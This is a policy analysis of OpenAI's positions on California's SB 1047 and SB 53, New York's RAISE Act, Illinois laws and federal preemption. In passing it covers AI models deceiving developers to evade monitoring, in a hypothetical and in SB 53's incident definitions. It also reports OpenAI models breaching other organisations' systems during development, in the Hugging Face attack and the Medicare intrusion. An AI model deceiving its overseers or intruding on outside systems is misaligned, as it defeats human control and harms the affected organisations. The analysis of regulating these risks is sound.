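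KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* slightly overstated one change to the bill when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The final text still allowed a lawsuit over an imminent threat. Some amendments made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, which earlier drafts had only required them to send to the new division. Still, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED after the veto that the bill had been "watered down" and that its value was mainly symbolic.

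OpenAI announced its opposition six days after these amendments. Its letter mentions the Board of Frontier Models but not the division that the amendments removed, so the company was apparently objecting to the softer version of the bill.

### Kwon's argument

On August 21, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, with a copy to Governor Gavin Newsom. The legislature had ten days left to pass bills. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for engaging with OpenAI over several months and supported the aim of developing frontier models safely. He gave five main reasons for opposing the bill:

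1. The gravest risks, such as biological and nuclear weapons, are matters of national security, and federal agencies have the expertise to manage them.
2. States that tried to manage them too would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists and leave both with less expertise.
3. A patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, while federal policy would help the United States compete with China and lead on global standards.
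4. The bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state.
5. Federal work was already under way, through President Biden's executive order on AI, voluntary commitments and bills in Congress.

Kwon also said OpenAI had endorsed S. 4178, a Senate bill to give the US AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress, and two other bills on access to research computing and AI education. He accepted some state regulation of AI, saying that states could usefully pass laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

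OpenAI also emailed the letter to at least one news outlet, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. It was more open about this letter than about its EU white paper.

### How well the argument holds up

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not addressed the bill's specific provisions, The Decoder reported. Wiener was nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the powers of the Attorney General and the board, he objected only to a state being in charge of them. Kwon didn't explain what was wrong with a protocol, an audit or a shutdown capability, or suggest any amendment.

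The national security argument is the strongest of the five. Federal agencies know far more than California's about weapons, and a model released in one state can quickly reach the others. But the bill drew on federal expertise by requiring developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and requiring California's own guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the institute's. It also would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Kwon gave good reasons to prefer a federal law, but California's legislators had to choose between a state law and none.

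The worry about scarce specialists was more convincing before Wiener dropped the new division. That left the board, with three seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity, and some staff to write rules each year. Developers and private auditors would have done most of the technical work. Good auditors are also scarce, and the bill would have increased demand for them, but Kwon didn't raise this.

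A patchwork of state laws is expensive mainly when the laws conflict. A developer could have used its California protocol everywhere unless another state required something incompatible. OpenAI also welcomed state laws on deepfakes and hiring bias, where 50 different sets of rules would be at least as awkward and would affect many more companies. Kwon could answer that those subjects don't involve national security, but then the patchwork argument depends on his national security argument and adds little to it.

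Wiener called the warning that companies would leave the state a "tired argument". He pointed out that the bill would apply to any business offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI could not have avoided the bill by moving to Texas. Wiener's reply doesn't address the other half of Lofgren's warning, that companies might keep their models out of California, and she could point to Meta, which had just withheld some models from Europe. But doing the same in California would have meant giving up one of the world's largest markets, and Kwon offered no evidence that any company planned to.

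Kwon's weakest argument concerned federal work on AI. As he described them, the three bills in Congress would have funded or supported useful things, but none would have required developers to test models before release. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report some test results, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory testing. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's order, but companies don't sign executive orders. He seems to have confused it with the White House commitments of July 2023.

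Wiener also replied that the bill asked the large AI laboratories "to do what they've already committed to doing". This was largely true of the safety work, given OpenAI's White House and Seoul commitments. But the company had not agreed to yearly compliance audits, reports to a state within 72 hours, or fines if it failed. A company could intend to keep its voluntary promises and still not want a state prosecutor to judge whether it had. Kwon's letter did not mention fines or lawsuits, though, so it is not evidence that they were OpenAI's real concern.

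OpenAI's conduct fits parts of its cooperation pledge. It talked for months with the state senator who wrote the bill, and it openly opposed the bill and gave its reasons. But the only alternative it offered was federal law, which he had no power to enact.

### The former employees' protest

The day after Kwon's letter, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill.

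Saunders and Kokotajlo spent much of their letter arguing that the public could not rely on voluntary promises. They said OpenAI had made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or lose vested shares worth millions of dollars, and had violated its own safety procedures by releasing GPT-4 in India. They particularly valued the bill's whistleblower protection because employees would be the first to know about such lapses. They wrote that no federal measure Kwon cited had anything similar.

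They also accused OpenAI of arguing in bad faith. In their view, the company knew that federal efforts were no substitute for SB 1047, and its warning of an exodus from California was as empty as its earlier warning about leaving Europe. They contrasted Altman's repeated calls for regulation with his opposition once "actual regulation is on the table".

OpenAI answered that Saunders and Kokotajlo had mischaracterised its position, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. It had a point about bad faith, for which they gave little evidence. Altman had called for regulation before Congress in 2023, so OpenAI did not invent its preference for federal rules to defeat Wiener's bill. But he had also proposed licensing powerful models, and SB 1047 required no licence. OpenAI could therefore hardly complain that the bill was too strict, which may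 be why Kwon wrote about who should regulate and said so little about the rules themselves.

### Opponents outside the industry

Some of the bill's most influential opponents were Democratic politicians. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter of August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), two weeks before OpenAI did. She argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for the bill. No standard tests yet existed to show whether a model could cause a critical harm, so developers would be liable under guidance that did not exist. She also thought the bill neglected existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

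Lofgren was especially worried about open models, which anyone can download and adapt. She expected developers to stop releasing these models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. She also feared that nobody would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off. The bill's shutdown rule was narrower than she suggested, because it covered only copies that the developer controlled.

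After the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from Palo Alto, wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They welcomed the new publication rules and supported the whistleblower protection, but still opposed the bill. One reason, which would not have appealed to OpenAI, was their fear that rules for a handful of large firms would give those firms a chance to shape regulation and protect their own power.

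They also argued for federal regulation more credibly than Kwon did, because both had fought in Congress to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from preemption and had no general wish to weaken state law. But they thought California should defer to Congress on AI, since it crosses borders and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries about it.

Lofgren and Eshoo were among eight House Democrats from California who asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "more harmful than helpful" to the state's aims, as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Wiener might later have run against Pelosi's daughter for her seat, but Pelosi told KQED that her criticism had nothing to do with elections. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, wanted more consultation. Among academics, Andrew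 Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it.

Some of these critics had ties to the industry. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary hostile to the veto, pointed out that Google was a major donor to Lofgren and Eshoo and had lobbied hard against the bill. The donations are a reason for some caution, but Lofgren and Eshoo also defended open models, and OpenAI had little to gain from that because its main products were closed.

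After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and other members of Congress who had sought it to lead on national AI policy, particularly on the parts of SB 1047 they had praised (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

### The veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

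Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that its standards did not depend on whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions, and would apply strictly to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. It is hard to meet both objections. Covering small models would have burdened many more companies, and regulating by use runs into the problem EU legislators had with general-purpose systems such as GPT-3.

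Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with the claim that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. On the day of the veto, he announced that leading researchers would help California develop new safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

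Newsom's reasoning was closer to Lofgren's than to OpenAI's. Both wanted rules based on empirical evidence, and Newsom praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in Lofgren's August 7 letter, though this may be a coincidence. He shared OpenAI's concern for California's lead in AI, but so did nearly everyone else who opposed the bill.

OpenAI copied Governor Newsom on Kwon's letter and urged him not to sign the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. Many other companies and investors also tried to influence him, and some had closer ties to him. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired one of his confidants as a lobbyist, according to Transformer. Ron Conway, a Democratic donor close to Newsom, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill too. Conway owned stakes in OpenAI and two of its competitors, so his efforts are poor evidence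 of what OpenAI itself did.

Newsom may not have needed much persuading to veto the bill. "I want to maintain our innovation", he told a technology conference in September 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). OpenAI's opposition probably made the veto easier to defend, because the company had publicly asked for regulation. Nothing in the public record shows that Newsom would have signed the bill if OpenAI had not opposed it.

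## Did OpenAI oppose SB 53, and why did it later ask for a stricter version?

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers how California should regulate frontier models. Senator Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. OpenAI did not publicly call for the bill's defeat, but it asked Newsom to treat companies that had made certain other commitments as already compliant, which would have exempted OpenAI from most of the bill's requirements. A year later, OpenAI wanted California to make the law stricter.

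### What SB 53 requires

The researchers published their report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, one of the three leaders, had opposed SB 1047, but their recommendations mostly resembled that bill without its rules on legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Wiener's new bill relied on public disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the nearly final text, calls the bill "a very light-touch approach".

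The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Shortly after Newsom signed it, San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that it covered: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These large developers must:

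- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

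A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

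Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

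Under SB 53, a developer writes its own rules, and the state can punish the developer for breaking them or lying about them. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown rule or its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

### The letter of August 2025

On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, Lehane wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf. Without naming the bill, he wrote that the EU's Code of Practice "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California." He recommended that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework such as the Code or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had an agreement with CAISI, so it would have met both conditions.

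A hypothetical case shows which rules this would have set aside. Suppose a California developer has an agreement with CAISI but has not signed the Code. It publishes a framework in which it promises to add a particular safeguard before releasing any model that is good at hacking, then releases such a model without the safeguard. A month later, its staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

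Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek a fine for the missing safeguard, and the developer would have 15 days to report the deception. Lehane's proposal would have removed both the fine and the reporting duty, because the developer would have counted as compliant from the day it signed an agreement with CAISI. It also would not have needed to publish a framework. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so no federal duty would have replaced the state's.

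A developer that had signed the EU Code would still have had to send documents to the AI Office in Brussels, but California would have had no right to them. Transformer noted that the Code did not require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone. Under Lehane's wording, signing the Code was enough, whether or not the company followed it.

His argument about expertise was reasonable, since federal agencies can run tests that need classified information and California cannot. But SB 53 did not require California to test any models. It mostly required companies to publish documents, which takes no special expertise from the state and little extra work from a company that already writes the same documents for the EU.

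In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) also said it was worried about small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The bill's main duties already excluded companies with less than $100 million in revenue, and the exemption Lehane proposed would have helped frontier developers, which are rarely small. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote at the time that OpenAI had never laid out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", Transformer reported.

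The final law includes a stricter version of Lehane's idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict and is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. Neither a voluntary testing agreement nor the EU Code would obviously qualify.

### Who weakened the bill?

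SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. That version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay that California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an earlier analysis, explained as time for the new auditing industry to grow. Wiener amended the bill in late August and again on September 5. According to the committee's September analysis, the changes "to address opposition concerns" included:

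- dropping the audits
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protection
- limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm
- letting companies report the risks of internally used models to the state in confidence, where earlier drafts had required publication

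The change to incident reports narrowed the rule on stolen models. San Francisco Public Press found that the July draft would have made companies report the theft of a model's weights if it could lead to safety risks. After September 5, the bill required a report only if the theft resulted in injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the paper that someone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away, so a report made only after an injury may come too late.

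Nobody has taken responsibility for particular edits. Wiener's communications director said the edits came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had proposed which changes, Wiener's office said it could not answer. For a later investigation of the whistleblower rules, the paper requested legislative records and received only letters sent to other committees.

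Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, gave that investigation the most specific account. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. The final law protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Gandhi did not name the companies, so his account shows that the industry influenced the text but not that OpenAI did.

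The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12, the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

### Did OpenAI oppose it?

Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, has said that the company did not oppose SB 53. But the journalist Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, and Constantin (2026) made the same point in the headline *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

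Some evidence supports Kwon. Lehane did not ask Newsom to veto anything. The Assembly committee, in the summary of its September analysis, named the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents and listed three more business groups, including TechNet, as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. It did not name OpenAI. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, later described OpenAI's position as "soft support" with a warning about a patchwork of state laws.

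But a company can lobby against a bill's effects without opposing the bill. A month before the final votes, Lehane asked for an exemption that would have covered OpenAI. Over the previous year, OpenAI had also hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats, according to a Politico report that Transformer cited. And in its lawsuit with Musk, it sent nonprofit critics subpoenas that included requests for information about SB 53.

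The documents therefore show OpenAI trying to escape the bill's main duties, but they do not show it trying to defeat the bill. Kwon's statement is defensible if "oppose" means taking a formal position against passage, but it omits OpenAI's most important request. Lehane's claim in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 was true when he wrote it, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had supported the bill in 2025, when its approval might have helped Wiener keep the audits.

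The letter was still better than the one about SB 1047. OpenAI published it and proposed something California could enact. But it did poorly on burden, because the proposal would have reduced OpenAI's own duties to almost nothing.

### The first complaint under the law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

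OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards on models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so such a release would violate the law even if the model never hurt anyone.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI believed the model lacked long-range autonomy but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it, so it had relied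 on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Even if it was, OpenAI had chosen it and could have corrected it before the release. If a company can wait until it releases a model to explain what its framework means, it can avoid most violations. SB 53 is meant to prevent this by requiring a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A court would probably have to decide whether OpenAI's clarification was a material change.

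The allegation remains unproven. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

### New York and Illinois

By late 2025, OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future were lobbying New York Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the state's RAISE Act into line with SB 53, according to the later San Francisco Public Press investigation. The legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Its reporting rule covered incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

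The lobbying appeared to work at first. City & State New York, quoted in the investigation, reported that Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the whole bill and substituted language "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53. The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted and kept some of their stronger provisions, and Hochul signed the act in December. OpenAI's first practical support for SB 53 was an attempt to replace a stricter bill with it, not support for more regulation. The substitution would have helped OpenAI because the company already had to obey the California law.

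OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 315 is better evidence that its position changed. The law, enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had dropped the same requirement the year before. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), written on July 15, lists independent audits, published safety frameworks and incident reports among the core elements that states should adopt. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed a bill that contained all three.

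OpenAI also reportedly backed a different Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability. Lehane does not mention such a bill in his July or September accounts of the state laws OpenAI supports. That doesn't disprove the reports, since a company may prefer not to advertise such a position, but confirming them would require a letter or a record of testimony. If the reports are right, OpenAI was accepting audits while trying to reduce what it would have to pay after a disaster.

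In the same July post, Lehane told policymakers to "guard against mission creep". He argued that states should leave significant national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts, who could handle them better. He also warned against "performative" laws and a patchwork of conflicting rules. Kwon had made a stronger version of the national security argument in 2024, using it to reject state regulation of frontier safety altogether. Lehane used it only to limit what states should add to the laws they had passed.

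### The request of August 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed later in July, exposed a gap in SB 53. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke this behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

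The September 2025 amendments had narrowed some of these categories, although the earlier wording might not have covered the attack either. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have applied, but he is not a neutral judge, since he wrote both bills and is running for Congress. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the attack.

On August 21, two years to the day after Kwon's letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI called the law an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" in a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to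 ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI was asking for a specific new duty, but a narrow one. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would exclude a model that escaped and attacked nobody, and perhaps one that deleted another company's files without reading them.

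Lehane proposed a broader rule on September 9. Developers would have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models broke through during development or evaluation, if the models materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The next day, OpenAI notified Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion, twelve weeks after it happened. The company may have been applying its new standard to an old incident, but the delay shows why legislators might prefer a deadline in days to the word "prompt".

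The August request came ten days before California's legislators finished passing bills for the year, which left little time to amend SB 53. If OpenAI wanted the change in 2026, it would have done better to ask soon after the attack. On September 18, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

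### Four more California bills

On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) endorsed four California bills that legislators had already passed. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before (he did not say which) and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

| Bill | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Creates a voluntary system for independent organisations to assess AI risks | Newsom signed it on September 9 |
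| AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency | Newsom signed it on September 9 |
| SB 1119 | Protects children who use companion chatbots | Newsom signed it on September 10 |
| AB 1864 | Requires companies that make synthetic genes, or the machines for making them, to follow federal screening standards | The legislature passed it; Newsom's decision is unconfirmed |

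OpenAI gave up little by endorsing SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed both bills on the day OpenAI announced its support, so the endorsements can hardly have affected whether they became law. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. The California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Lehane added that OpenAI would still prefer the federal government to require technical assessments. However, the two laws could make later audit requirements easier to write, because California will have a list of auditors and rules for judging them. AB 1864 places its duties on the gene-synthesis industry.

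SB 1119 is a different law, known as Adam's Law, as the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* confirms. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It requires operators of companion chatbots to estimate users' ages, assess risks before release, offer crisis support, undergo independent audits and give parents control over certain settings. Families can sue over some violations, including failures to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs.

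OpenAI took part in the negotiations over this bill. Its vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, worked with the bill's three authors, and the talks sometimes became heated, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. Forlini's source would not say which points were contentious. OpenAI said its role was to teach legislators how its models work and how a chatbot differs from social media. It also said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

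One likely subject was memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. The law limits it by default for children. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised legislators for trying to preserve "responsible uses" of it. Her list of seven requirements that OpenAI strongly supported left out the families' right to sue. OpenAI nevertheless endorsed the whole bill in *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), an August 28 letter to Newsom, writing that it "strongly supports" the bill.

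Of the four endorsements, this one is the strongest evidence of OpenAI's willingness to accept binding rules. The bill applied directly to its best-known product and exposed the company to lawsuits, and OpenAI announced its support before Newsom had decided whether to sign it. But the bill was popular, passing the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and publicly opposing a child safety bill named after a boy who had used ChatGPT would have hurt OpenAI badly.

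### Explaining the change

OpenAI says it changed its position because its models became much more capable. This fits the events of August and September well. Around then, OpenAI said that its coming model, Astra, had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. The explanation fits less well with OpenAI's endorsement of the three state safety laws in June and its promotion of SB 53 in New York the previous winter, because both came before the jump in capabilities that Lehane cited.

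The Hugging Face attack best explains the August request. OpenAI asked for the change a month after disclosing the attack, and its definition of a serious incident closely matches what happened. The company had learned from its own failure that developers need to watch models before release, and it could also expect legislators to write a rule on this with or without its help. Either motive would have led it to ask for roughly the same amendment.

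Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported a possible commercial motive. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, said stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies by making smaller rivals pay for monitoring, staff and internal reviews. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law forcing competitors to pay for similar safeguards would remove the disadvantage this created for OpenAI. Kimura added that the rules might still be necessary.

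One weakness in his explanation is that SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Lehane also asked in September for frontier rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and to spare start-ups. Rules with that scope would burden Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which can afford to comply. They would protect OpenAI from small companies only if legislators later lowered the threshold or a start-up grew quickly enough to cross it.

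Public hostility probably made opposition more politically damaging, but it doesn't by itself explain the timing of OpenAI's shift. A survey by the campaign group TechEquity, cited by San Francisco Public Press in 2025, had already found that 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws, yet OpenAI was asking for an exemption that summer. By August 2026 OpenAI faced much more specific pressure, with the Attorney General investigating the company and members of Congress demanding its records.

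OpenAI's planned share offering may help explain its June endorsements, since it filed preliminary papers for the offering that month. Investors tend to dislike legal uncertainty, and a few similar state laws are easier to plan for than a long fight over each one. Quiroz-Gutierrez also suggested that the August request could help OpenAI show investors and regulators that it favours safe development. But stricter monitoring slows research and costs money, which a company preparing to sell shares might want to avoid. No document connects the offering with OpenAI's policy on state laws, and the timing may be a coincidence.

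The change most likely had several causes. OpenAI first accepted state laws that it could no longer prevent and wanted to keep similar to one another, and the summer's events then pushed it to ask for more. That would explain why it asked New York to copy SB 53 but in August asked for additions to it.

More evidence could help show which explanation is right. An internal draft of the August proposal from before the attack would support OpenAI's account that rising capabilities changed its mind. So would a statement of which September bills it had previously declined to endorse, and why. If OpenAI wants protection from rivals, it will probably favour lower revenue thresholds or detailed rules based on its own practices eventually. If the share offering or public anger is the main cause, its support will probably weaken once the shares are sold or public attention moves elsewhere. The most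 useful test would be whether OpenAI supports a rule that burdens it more than its competitors, such as mandatory reporting of every past incident in which its models entered someone else's systems. The amendment OpenAI requested will also need exact wording if California takes it up in 2027. OpenAI's private comments on that wording, if they become public, should show whether it still wants the duty when legislators are ready to impose it.

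## What does OpenAI want federal law to do to state AI laws?

OpenAI wants Congress to write binding safety rules for frontier models and then stop the states from regulating the same risks. In 2025 it asked for relief from state law and offered only voluntary cooperation in return. Its current proposal is much better, but it would still leave the states with little say over frontier safety.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

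Different forms of preemption would affect California's incident-reporting rule very differently. Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Suppose Congress passes a law that gives developers 30 days to report the same incidents to a federal agency.

If the federal law is a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, California can keep its 15-day deadline or shorten it to three days, and developers have to comply with both federal and state law. If the federal law is a ceiling, the federal 30-day deadline replaces California's, and the state cannot bring back the shorter one even after an incident shows that 30 days is too long.

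A moratorium bars states from enforcing their AI laws for some period and puts nothing in their place. A developer in California would then have no legal duty to report the incident to any American authority.

A federal ceiling can be stricter than the state law it replaces. If Congress required reports within 24 hours, developers would face a tougher rule in all 50 states, most of which have no rule now. But the states would lose the power to go further, which matters most when the technology changes faster than Congress updates the law.

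### The exchange OpenAI proposed in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for President Trump's AI Action Plan, a federal policy statement then in preparation. OpenAI complained about the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. It proposed that companies voluntarily let the federal government examine their models in return for protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

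OpenAI's main argument was that Chinese developers would benefit if American companies had to comply with overly burdensome state laws. This argument is reasonable for rules that would delay a release by months, but much less convincing for rules that require a company to publish its safety framework or report an incident, because a large developer can do both without slowing its research much.

For companies that joined, the exchange would have worked almost like a moratorium on state AI laws, because a voluntary federal arrangement would have replaced their duties under those laws. Lehane's August letter to Governor Newsom proposed a similar exchange for California.

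Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulations, and he asked for one light-touch federal framework. Two years earlier, he had asked Congress to license the most powerful models.

### The moratorium fight

Later that month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Senators tried to keep the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

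Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered onerous, and asked his advisers to draft preemption legislation for Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect in January as planned.

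Lehane wrote sympathetically of a federal moratorium in 2025. That is weaker evidence than a formal endorsement of the House's text, but it is consistent with OpenAI's request to the White House two months before the House vote. It is hard to reconcile with his September 2026 call for states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acts. If the House's moratorium had become law, California almost certainly could not have enforced SB 53, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to pass the laws that OpenAI now recommends to Congress as a model.

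### What OpenAI offers now

OpenAI states its current position most clearly in its policy agenda of June 3, 2026. "With a comprehensive federal framework in place", OpenAI wrote, it supports preempting state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". Under this position, the state laws stay in force until Congress has replaced them.

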